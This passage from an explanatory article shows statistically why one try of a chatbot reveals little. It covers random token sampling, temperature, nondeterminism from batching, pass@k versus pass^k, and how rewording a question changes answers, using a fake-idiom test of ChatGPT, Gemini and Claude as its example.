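# Sampling randomness, prompt sensitivity and how much a single AI anecdote shows

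## What one try of a language model observes

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models. A chatbot's answers to the same question may differ because the software picks its words partly at random. Rewording the question may also change the answer. Much of what people believe about these systems comes from anecdotes, meaning reports of one or a few tries, usually without a count of how many the tester made. How far an anecdote should change anyone's view of a model is a statistical question that depends on what a single try observes.

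A typical published example is Tom's Guide's *I invented a fake idiom to test AI chatbots*. The technology journalist Amanda Caswell asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to define a phrase she had made up, "I've got ketchup in my pocket and mustard up my sleeve". ChatGPT gave a dictionary-style entry with a meaning (roughly, chaotic but prepared), notes on tone and the false claim that the phrase was popular on social media. Gemini's answer noted that the phrase was not a standard idiom, then used the real expression about an ace up one's sleeve to work out what a speaker might mean. Claude's answer stated that the phrase was not an established English expression and declined to make up a definition. Only Claude, in Caswell's words, "called my bluff". She also drew broader conclusions, recommending Claude for factual integrity, ChatGPT for creative storytelling and Gemini for logical analysis.

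Caswell printed her exact prompt and quoted from the answers, which is more than many such pieces do. She did not state how many times she asked each chatbot, whether she tried other wordings, or which version of each model she used. She probably got one answer from each. The verdict also depends on how she graded the answers. Gemini's answer flagged the idiom as non-standard, so a more lenient grader would have counted two successes, and the headline would not have held.

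Reports that one model got a good answer where another did not are still a popular format. In November, Caswell (2026) compared two of the newest models on five everyday tasks in *I tested GPT-6.2 vs. Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 5 tasks*. The headline verdict was that "it wasn't even close".

### Prompts, tokens and tries

A language model processes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a prompt, which is the text a user sends, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

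For any exact prompt and settings, a language model has a definite probability of giving each possible answer before any answer appears. The full set of these probabilities is the response distribution. A try (or sample) is one answer to one prompt in a fresh conversation, which is one draw from the response distribution. The conversation has to be fresh because a chatbot's earlier exchanges become part of its input, so typing "are you sure?" under an answer gives a first try of a longer prompt.

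In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) write, "A single response is one realization of a random variable". They propose a method drawn from their field, financial risk modelling. It involves fixing the model, the prompt and the settings, running the task N times with no shared context, and grouping the answers that mean the same thing. If n of the N answers fall into a group, n/N estimates that group's probability. Grouping matters because two long answers rarely match word for word. A thousand differently phrased replies to the ketchup question might reduce to three groups: those that define the idiom as real, those that flag it and interpret it anyway, and those that decline. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also warn that rare answers may never appear in a finite sample, and that an outsider can't verify that repeated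 runs on a company's servers are independent.

Once a tester has decided which answers count as good, the success rate is the total probability of those answers. Each try is like one toss of a coin that lands heads with that probability, which the tester doesn't know. One head proves that the coin can land heads, but it doesn't establish whether heads come up 20% of the time or 95%.

Comparing several chatbots on one try each is like tossing several coins once each. Suppose three chatbots are equally gullible, and each rejects an invented idiom a third of the time. In about 44% of such comparisons, exactly one of them will reject the idiom, and chance will determine which one. The user could then report that "only one called my bluff", even though the three chatbots are equally likely to do so.

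Researchers who work with these models run into the same difficulty. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen of them for *Beyond One Output*. One said it was "a huge problem" for anyone revising prompts that an answer produced by one model might equally have been produced by another. Response distributions can also be much narrower than a person would guess. When Reif and colleagues asked a model many times for a short biography of a made-up historical figure, most of the characters were named Elara, a pattern nobody could have seen from one biography.

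### Three success rates

Someone who asks a chatbot the ketchup question may want to know any of three things, and it is easy to confuse them.

| Success rate for | What stays the same | What varies between tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one wording | the exact prompt and the settings | the random draw of tokens |
| one question over many wordings | the request and its correct answer | the wording and the draw |
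| a kind of task | the type of request | the question, the wording and the draw |

In Caswell's test, the success rate for one wording covers only her sentence as she typed it. The success rate for the question also covers paraphrases, such as asking what people mean when they talk about ketchup in their pocket and mustard up their sleeve. The success rate for the kind of task also covers other invented idioms, or perhaps false premises in general. Her advice about which chatbot to trust concerns a very broad kind of task.

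Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) formalize these ideas in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. They call the underlying question an inquiry and each equivalent way of asking it a formulation. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" are two formulations of one inquiry. An inquiry's accessibility is the probability of success over its reasonable formulations. Averaging accessibility over many inquiries gives the chance of success on a random question in a random wording. Each success rate in the table is an average of the one above it.

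The three success rates can differ widely, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on the ketchup prompt as typed, and 50% and 40% of the time on two paraphrases. If users choose the three wordings equally often, its success rate for the question is 60%. If its success rates for two other invented idioms, also averaged over wordings, are 30% and 15%, its success rate for this small family of tasks is 35%.

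Now the tester makes one try and it succeeds. That success is a toss of the 90% coin, if she cares only about the prompt as typed. It is also a toss of the 60% coin if she thinks of her wording as one that happened to come up among the three, and a toss of the 35% coin if the idiom happened to come up as well. At every level she has exactly one draw. (If she picked the wording or the idiom for effect, she doesn't quite have even that at the wider levels.)

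Running the same prompt ten more times gives the tester more samples of its 90% success rate, but still tests only one wording and one idiom. She could correctly become confident that the model nearly always handles her sentence, yet badly overrate it on invented idioms.

Real test results show the same layering. NIST's *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark (a standard test set) from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. One of its illustrations uses two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both. The models were more consistent across repeated tries at the same table question than at the same logic question, but their results varied more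 from one table question to the next. A single try would not reveal this difference, since on either set it comes out right about five times in six. The difference matters when a tester has to decide whether to repeat her question or find a new one.

In a companion piece, Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with an 'unhinged recipe'*, Caswell informally tried several requests of the same kind. She asked the three chatbots for a tater tot cheesecake recipe, and only Claude questioned the premise before helping. She added that banana bread lasagna, hot dog ice cream and popcorn nachos had given the same results. Four dishes are better evidence than one, even though she gave no count of tries for each. It is less clear what they are evidence of, because a recipe for a dish nobody has made yet is a reasonable request, and Caswell herself allowed that the cheesecake might be delicious.

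Which model looks better can depend on the kind of task the tester has in mind. Arena, a platform for comparing models, has published results from BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions that use real professional terms in ways that make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected the premise in 91% of cases, against 48% each for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The result calls for some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three models that graded the answers. Still, a gap of 43 points over 100 questions is too wide to be explained by luck in sampling, and the result agrees with the ketchup test.

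*FFE-Hallu* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for invented Persian idioms. It tested six models on 200 fabricated idioms and proverbs, asking both whether each one was real and whether it was fake. Averaged over the two framings, GPT-4.1 accepted 14.5% of the fabrications as genuine and Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 61.75%, the second-worst result of the six. Claude's rate was 78.5% under one framing and 45% under the other. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because the models were older, the language was different and the question was directly about authenticity. But resisting made-up things evidently covers more than one kind of task, with different success rates.

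The BullshitBench figures also suggest how weakly a single comparison reflects the underlying rates. Suppose the ketchup question were typical of those hundred questions, and the three chatbots' answers were independent of one another. Claude would then be the only one to reject the premise in about 25% of runs. The most common outcome, at about 45%, would be that Claude and exactly one of the other two rejected it. So Caswell may well have been right about which chatbot was more likely to reject the premise, but the same models could easily have given her different results to write about on another evening.

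### How people test in practice

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about "vibe-testing", or judging a model by trying one's own prompts on it. Of the volunteers, 82% had done this. Asked what they typically do, 73% said they try tasks from their own work, 65% said they compare the outputs of different models, and only 39% said they re-run the same prompt. Respondents could choose several answers and the overlap is unknown, but the figures imply that at least a quarter of them compare models without habitually checking how much one model's answers vary.

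Of the respondents, 51% improvise their prompts and 10% keep a consistent set. When they judge answers, 92% count correctness among the things that matter most, while 20% count stability or consistency. However, 32% said benchmarks measure stability badly.

These numbers are rough. Itzhak and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through posts on X and Reddit. About 47% were AI or machine-learning experts, another 47% had a technical background, and 92% used AI tools daily. With about fifty answers to each question, the 39% figure has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, even before accounting for who volunteered. We also can't tell from a ticked box whether someone re-runs a prompt twice or twenty times. People this interested in testing models probably re-run prompts more often than the general public does, but that is my guess, and I wouldn't adjust the figures based on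 it.

Reif and colleagues' thirteen interviewees, nearly all of them academic researchers, were more careful. They often sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt. One recruited her husband and a graduate student, before she could automate the job, to run prompts by hand hundreds of times and look for rare behaviour. Others found even a handful of long answers tiring to compare. Reif and colleagues also cite earlier work by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, who watched people write prompts and saw them over-generalise. Some stopped as soon as the behaviour they wanted appeared once, and others dropped a promising prompt after one failure.

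When the number of tries is limited, it is sometimes better to use new prompts than to re-run the same one. When Itzhak and colleagues built an automated version of vibe-testing, they took 100 programming problems from each of two benchmarks and collected one answer per prompt to save money. This design can't measure how reliably a model solves any particular problem, but it is sensible for comparing models on short programming tasks in general, because each new problem samples a new question as well as a new answer.

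## Why the same prompt gives different answers

The same prompt can give different answers because the model draws tokens at random, and because the probabilities behind the draw shift slightly between requests. The random draw explains most of the variety in wording that people notice.

### From scores to a drawn token

The token probabilities start out as scores, one for every entry in the model's vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The scores (engineers call them logits) can be positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

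$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here s_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can choose. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1, their exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, so the first token has a probability of 7.39/10.11, or 73%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles both scores before the same calculation, which widens the gap and raises the first token's probability to 88%. A temperature of 2 halves them, which lowers it to 62%. The model's original scores are the same in all three cases. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same percentages.

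To draw a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, generates a number in that range and picks the token whose stretch contains it. In the example at temperature 1, any number below 0.73 selects the first token. The numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but repeats exactly if it starts from the same value, known as the seed. Someone who controls the seed, the model and the computing conditions can therefore replay a "random" answer token for token, as *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out, but users of commercial chatbots have very little control over these.

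At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts the setting usually skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token every time. This is called greedy decoding. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before they draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

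The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) gives an example in which the same model suggested an unconventional name for a cat three times at a low temperature of 0.2. All three names included "Sir Whiskerflame", but only two included "von Purrington".

*Min-k Sampling* (2026) gives a model's probabilities for the next word after the prompt "The capital of France is". At temperature 1, "Paris" had a probability of 49.8%, "a" had 18.9%, "known" had 5.7% and "the" had 4.3%. The model would therefore continue with something other than "Paris" about half the time. Some of those answers could still be correct, because "a" might begin "a city on the Seine called Paris".

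### How one token changes the rest

Once two runs of the same prompt draw different tokens, the model is continuing two different texts, so its probabilities for later tokens may differ too.

Long answers rarely repeat word for word because the model samples each token. If every token in a 100-token answer had a 95% chance of being drawn, the chance of getting that exact answer would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Many of the other answers would mean the same thing, but some would not.

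The effect can be larger in agents, which are programs that let a model act in repeated steps, such as running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which an agent had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, the first continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file and ended with new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

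Bjarnason and colleagues picked this pair to illustrate the mechanism, so it doesn't show how often a trivial difference in phrasing decides an outcome. They did find that runs commonly split early. With one of their agents at temperature 1, half of the pairs of runs they compared had split by about the fifth token.

Sampling has more opportunities to affect the answer in reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Hydari and Iqbal note that this working is itself a sequence of generated tokens, subject to the same sampling as any other text. A one-word answer from a reasoning model may therefore depend on thousands of draws.

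Both Django runs were at temperature 0, so the software made no random draws, and the difference must have come from somewhere else.

### Why temperature 0 does not make a hosted model repeatable

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three digits of precision, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100 because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A language model performs a vast number of additions to compute each set of scores, so adding in a different order can produce slightly different scores.

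*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the variation to changes in batch size. A batch is the group of requests from different users that a server processes together, and its size depends on how busy the server is. The software may add numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes, which can change a token's score very slightly. The paper argues that the common earlier explanation, that graphics chips (GPUs) finish parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, because the same calculation on the same chip normally gives exactly the same result. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had believed the older explanation, found the argument convincing.

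*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which He's team generated 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The completions first differed at the 103rd token. When the team switched to routines that give the same result whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is good evidence that the batch problem caused the variation, but one prompt can't establish how many different texts to expect in general.

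The fix makes a model slower to serve. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the original version cuts throughput by about 61.5%, and that the version adapted by the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, cuts it by about 34%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the adaptation. A company that serves millions of chats has little reason to accept such a loss just to give users identical answers.

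*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared prompts run alone with the same prompts run in batches of 50 on the same chip. The highest-scoring token changed for 1.0% of the prompts. A long answer contains hundreds of tokens, so even a small risk per token adds up. If each token had an independent 1% risk of changing, a 100-token answer would be unchanged only 37% of the time.

Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a tiny change in the scores can alter the choice only when the top two tokens are almost tied. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which one fixed prompt produced different answers in different batches, and it proposes a near-tie as the likely reason. The experimenters didn't record the scores where the answers split, so the explanation for that case remains an inference.

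A model's answers can also change with the number and type of GPUs and the batch size, as Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Reasoning models were especially affected, because a small rounding difference early on could lead to a different line of reasoning. A large service may run several types of chip, and a user can't tell which one handled a request.

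For ordinary prompts, temperature 0 still removes most of the variety in wording. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the share of distinct outputs across repeated runs of the same prompt. At temperature 0, the share was about 24% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for a small Llama model. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a different text. Both models are old and small by current standards, and the measure counts any change in wording as a new output.

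### Who can set the temperature

Many testers can't follow the common advice to set the temperature to 0, because ordinary chat apps generally have no such control. Temperature is mainly a setting for developers who send requests to a model from their own software, and even they can't set it for some reasoning models.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of how 38 models handled graduate economics questions, includes a June 2026 check of which models apply the temperature setting. OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family don't support it, and a request sent directly to OpenAI with a temperature returns an error. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, accepts the same request, but the setting has no effect. DeepSeek's reasoning model also accepts the setting without applying it. Claude models with reasoning mode off, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several open models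 do apply it.

The study requested temperature 0 every time. In its pilot runs, DeepSeek R1 still changed its final answer in about one case in five when given the same question again. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more consistent, but not perfectly. R1 ignores the temperature setting, so its changes were probably ordinary random draws, though someone who didn't know this might have attributed them to the small rounding effects that remain at temperature 0.

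Even the default temperature may be unknown. For *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), researchers sent 200 identical requests to each of several current models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5, on 1 September 2026. They used the default temperature and recorded it as unknown because the companies' interfaces didn't disclose it. So an informal comparison of two chatbots usually also compares two undisclosed temperature settings.

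When testers can choose the temperature, the most useful setting is normally the one that people will use, since the temperature is part of the system under test. A temperature of 0 may not give the fairest picture. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of its tasks at the recommended temperature of 1 and only 20.4% at 0. Another, built on Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and at 0.

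### How much scores vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest experiment described here. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects in which automated tests check whether the agent has succeeded. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the surrounding programs that give a model its tools) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations on the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

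The score from a single run is the share of the 500 problems that the agent solved. The best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, although the experimenters changed nothing between runs. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the scores steadier. If two agents are run once each, a lead of two or three points could easily be luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to detect gaps of various sizes.

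The result of a single task can vary much more. In SaaS-Bench (2026), another benchmark for agents, the score on one task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 over three runs.

An average over many tasks is much steadier than the result of a single attempt. Suppose an agent solves each task half the time. A single attempt scores either 0% or 100%, so it always misses the true rate by 50 points. Over 500 such tasks, the lucky and unlucky attempts mostly cancel out. The typical error of the average is 50 points divided by the square root of 500 (about 22), or roughly 2.2 points.

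Bjarnason and colleagues' scores varied even less than that, with standard deviations (the usual measure of typical error) of 0.7 to 1.8 points. This is probably because the agents' chance of solving many of the tasks was not close to 50%. A task that an agent always or never solves adds nothing to the variation between runs.

A benchmark average can be very stable while the results on many individual tasks are close to a coin toss. An anecdote usually describes one result on one task, so a user's report that a model failed and the model's excellent published score may both be accurate.

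### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures separate what an agent can do from what it does reliably. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For one task with success rate p and independent tries, they are:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

If a model succeeds 70% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (pass@5) is 99.8%, and its chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5) is 17%. An enthusiast who writes that the model almost always gets there within five tries and a critic who writes that it usually fails at least once would both be right.

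In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate both measures from a larger set of tries. Suppose an agent solved a task in 3 of 10 tries. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 21 of them contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The estimate of pass^5 is zero, because with only three successes, no set of five tries can be all successes. The benchmark figure for each measure is the average of its estimates over all tasks.

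Bjarnason and colleagues report these results for two of their agents:

| Model and scaffold | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks on which five tries would include both a success and a failure. That share is about 37% for the DeepSWE-preview agent and 27% for the stronger Devstral-2 agent. On those tasks, anyone who made five tries could have published an example of the same agent either succeeding or failing.

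The table also shows that the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so extra tries help a lot on some and hardly at all on others. If the DeepSWE-preview agent had a 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. In fact, the agent can be expected to fail all five tries on about 47% of the tasks.

These were open models, weaker than the best now available. If an agent solves nearly every task on the same benchmark, its results can't vary as much. But people also tend to give stronger agents harder and longer tasks, where they may again succeed only some of the time.

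The choice of standard matters for plain questions too. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked each question 100 times and found that a model's results depended heavily on the pass standard, which ranged from a bare majority of correct answers to a perfect record. A model that answers a question correctly 70 times passes by majority but fails if the standard is 90. The stricter standard makes sense for someone who will act on a single answer without checking it, while the looser one suits someone who can ask several times and take the most common answer.

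### Repetition compared with model and prompt

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the difference between answers to a creative task comes from chance, and how much from the model or the prompt. They gave 12 models 10 versions of a request for things to do with a plastic bottle. Using each model's default settings, they collected 100 answers for each pairing of model and prompt, 12,000 in all. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas, and the researchers also counted the ideas in each answer. They then divided the total variance (a measure of how widely the results spread) among its sources.

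| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeating the same prompt on the same model | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |

Chance had a modest effect on how original an answer was and a large effect on how many ideas it contained. How much a set of answers varies can therefore depend on what is measured.

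The percentages also give a rough estimate of how well a single try would rank two models, assuming that both the differences between models and the random variation follow bell curves. If someone picked two of these models at random and gave both the same prompt once, the model that was usually more original on that prompt would come out ahead about 87% of the time. For the number of ideas, the figure would be about 80%. Both are well above the 50% expected from guessing.

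But those estimates make the usual comparison look more reliable than it is. The twelve models ranged from Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, to Gemini 3 Pro, so many of the pairs were badly mismatched. Two leading models would probably be closer together, and chance would more often decide which did better. Only some of the ten prompts were minor rewordings, while others added an example, a creative persona or instructions about how to think, so the 36.4% share is not an estimate of the effect of paraphrasing. All of these results come from one creative task about one object.

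### Prompts that give almost the same answer every time

For some prompts, random sampling has very little effect on the answer, even at temperature 1. If one token's score is 5 points above its only rival's, softmax gives it a probability of 99.3%. Small numerical changes also matter less when one token is this likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across different chips and batch sizes, and found negligible variation when a probability was close to 0 or 1 but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8.

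Random sampling doesn't produce varied answers when the model's probabilities strongly favour one option, and this is clearest with short answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) repeatedly asked models for one-word answers at temperature 1, with any reasoning mode switched off. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, one small open model answered 42 in all 30 tries, according to the published data (*Qwen3 30B A3B Instruct 2507 Behavioral Fingerprint*). It chose blue as its favourite colour 29 times out of 30, and answered heads 86% of the time when asked to flip a coin. Uneven probabilities also explain why so many of the invented historical figures that Reif and colleagues collected were named Elara.

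It can be hard to guess from a question how much a model's answers will vary. *Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507 Behavioral Fingerprint* reports that a larger model from the same family also favoured 42, in 22 of 24 tries, but its most common favourite colour, crimson, came up only 8 times in 29. Asking the colour question once would have been an excellent guide to the smaller model's usual answer and a poor guide to the larger one's, and a reader could not have told this from a single reply of "blue" or "crimson".

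A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, because the wrong token may have nearly all the probability. Asking again won't help in that case, but rewording the question might.

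## How much the wording of a question matters

Rewording a question changes the token probabilities a model computes, so the answer can change even when the software makes no random draws. Prompt sensitivity is the variation in a model's success rate between wordings that ask for the same thing. Measuring it requires first deciding which wordings are equivalent.

### What counts as a paraphrase

A paraphrase rewords a request without changing what it asks for or its correct answer. "What is the capital of France?" and "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" can both be answered correctly with "Paris", but they aren't paraphrases because they ask for different things. Asking whether a made-up idiom is real and asking whether it is fake seek the same information, but they aren't paraphrases either, because the correct answer changes from no to yes.

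Some changes are harder to classify:

- **A changed format.** Labelling a list of options 1 to 4 instead of A to D barely alters the request. "Answer in one word" adds a requirement, so a reply with the right facts can now fail. The first change is close to a paraphrase and the second is not.
- **A forced choice.** Suppose a tester asks whether the ketchup phrase from Caswell's test means "prepared" or "disorganised". Neither option allows the best answer, which is that the phrase is not an idiom. Even when the options include the right answer, a model that picks blindly from four will be right a quarter of the time. A forced choice is a new question, which is also a problem for some political tests of chatbots.
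- **An added hint.** "Check first whether this is a real idiom" leaves the correct answer as it was but gives away part of the solution. It changes the request, so it is not a paraphrase.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use a looser rule in *Brittlebench*, counting a change as meaning-preserving if it doesn't alter the expected answer or remove information needed to reach it. Typos, extra spaces and added personas all count. The rule suits their aim of testing how models cope with messy input, but it means their overall figures mix paraphrases with other changes.

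Most studies use a language model to write the paraphrases, then filter them. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini and discarded any paraphrase that shared more than 80% of its words with the original. Two other models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each remaining paraphrase meant the same as the original. Another program checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human annotators then reviewed 1,072 pairs and agreed with the filter on 97% to 98% of them.

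People agree less about whether some kinds of rewording are acceptable. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had annotators judge machine-written paraphrases. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance), was at least 0.75 when only prepositions had changed, but between 0.16 and 0.23 when the paraphrases replaced words with synonyms. Most disputes were about whether a sentence sounded natural.

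### Questions answered under all, some or no wordings

Faghih and colleagues estimate a model's success rate for a question from the share of the question's wordings that the model answers correctly. They tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks, with reasoning modes off and greedy decoding. A typical question had 7 to 10 wordings. The table gives the share of questions that the median model answered correctly under all, some or none of their wordings.

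| Benchmark | All wordings | Some wordings | No wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.5% | 6.0% | 93.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 18.5% | 55.0% | 23.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 77.8% | 19.7% | 2.2% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 68.9% | 23.6% | 6.6% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 46.1% | 37.0% | 12.8% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 58.2% | 23.5% | 15.9% |

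(Each figure is a separate median over the models, so the rows needn't add up to 100%.)

The middle column covers everything from questions a model nearly always gets right to questions it nearly always gets wrong, so its size is less alarming than it looks. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering correctly on each of seven wordings, it would miss at least one about half the time. Testing more wordings can add questions to this column but never remove them. Some of the variation is also numerical noise, which persists at temperature 0. When Faghih and colleagues reran four models on GSM8K with the same wordings and settings, between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed.

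Other figures from the study show that a single reported failure or success can mislead. Of the GSM8K questions that the median model failed in their original wording, it answered 64% correctly under at least one other wording and 28% correctly under most wordings. On TruthfulQA, the corresponding figures were 56% and 13%. Of the questions that the median model answered correctly in their original wording, it failed 65% on TruthfulQA and 18% on GSM8K under at least one paraphrase.

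These reversals largely cancel out in a benchmark average. In an earlier study of 13 models, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), paraphrasing typically changed overall accuracy by 0 to 5 points. Yet for up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across the paraphrases. Grades for factual questions included "not attempted", so a wrong answer to one wording and an admission of ignorance on another also counted as different grades.

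### Wording compared with repetition

A model may answer two wordings of a question differently simply because its answers vary from one try to the next. To separate this randomness from the effect of wording, Faghih and colleagues gave four models (GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B) about 400 questions from three benchmarks. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at temperature 0.7. The researchers counted two answers as disagreeing if one was right and the other wrong. They compared how often answers to the same wording disagreed with how often answers to two different wordings did.

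In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two tries at a question disagreed more often when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the disagreement rate was 17.2% with different wordings and 6.6% with the same wording. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1% of questions right, so its results had little room to vary.

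A little algebra helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose a model's success rates for two wordings are p₁ and p₂. One try of each wording will disagree with this probability:

$$p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1) = \big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]+(p_1-p_2)^2$$

The part in square brackets is how often two tries of the same wording disagree, averaged over the two wordings. Changing the wording between tries adds the squared gap between the two success rates. With success rates of 90% and 50%, for example, two tries disagree 34% of the time on average if they use the same wording and 50% of the time if they use different ones, a difference of 16 percentage points, or 0.4 squared.

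A squared number can't be negative, so different wordings can never truly disagree less than repeated tries do. The direction of the result in those 11 settings was therefore expected, but its size is informative. For Qwen-3 8B, the extra disagreement was 10.6 points. The square root of 0.106 is about 0.33, so two wordings of the same TruthfulQA question typically had success rates about 33 points apart. This is a kind of average, and it could come from moderate gaps on many questions or complete reversals on a few.

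Bad paraphrases probably can't explain the 10.6-point gap. Human annotators disagreed with the filter on about 2% of TruthfulQA pairs, so perhaps 4% of comparisons between two paraphrases included a faulty one. Even if every faulty paraphrase had reversed the result, more than 6 points would remain.

Spreading five tries over five wordings, instead of repeating one wording, raised the chance of at least one success (pass@5) by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance of five successes (pass^5) by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Someone who repeats one prompt five times will therefore tend to underestimate what the model can do and overestimate how reliably it does it for people who use other wordings.

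Models with the same average can differ a lot on these two measures. For example, one model might always get half the questions right and always get the other half wrong, while another has a 50% chance of being right on each try at every question. Both average 50%. The first model succeeds at least once in five tries on 50% of questions, and all five times on the same 50%, while the second succeeds at least once on about 97% and all five times on about 3%.

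Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose average success rates were within 2 points of each other. In 62 of those pairs, one model more often succeeded on at least one of five wordings of a question, while the other more often succeeded on all five. In the clearest case, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had almost identical averages on MMLU, but LLaMA-3 was 10.0 points ahead when a model had to succeed on all five wordings and 9.3 points behind when one was enough.

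That finding is partly arithmetic. With two tries instead of five, the chance of at least one success plus the chance of two successes equals twice the average. If two models have the same average, the one that leads on one measure must trail by the same amount on the other. Most of the reversals were also small, with both gaps exceeding 2 points for only 11 of the 118 pairs. Still, the LLaMA example is large enough to matter to someone choosing between models, and the average alone would not have shown it.

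Most of the models in the study were small or medium-sized, and the four in the repetition experiment were well behind the best models of 2026. The results are good evidence that wording has an effect of its own, but weaker evidence of how large that effect is for the newest chatbots.

### How much is an artefact of scoring

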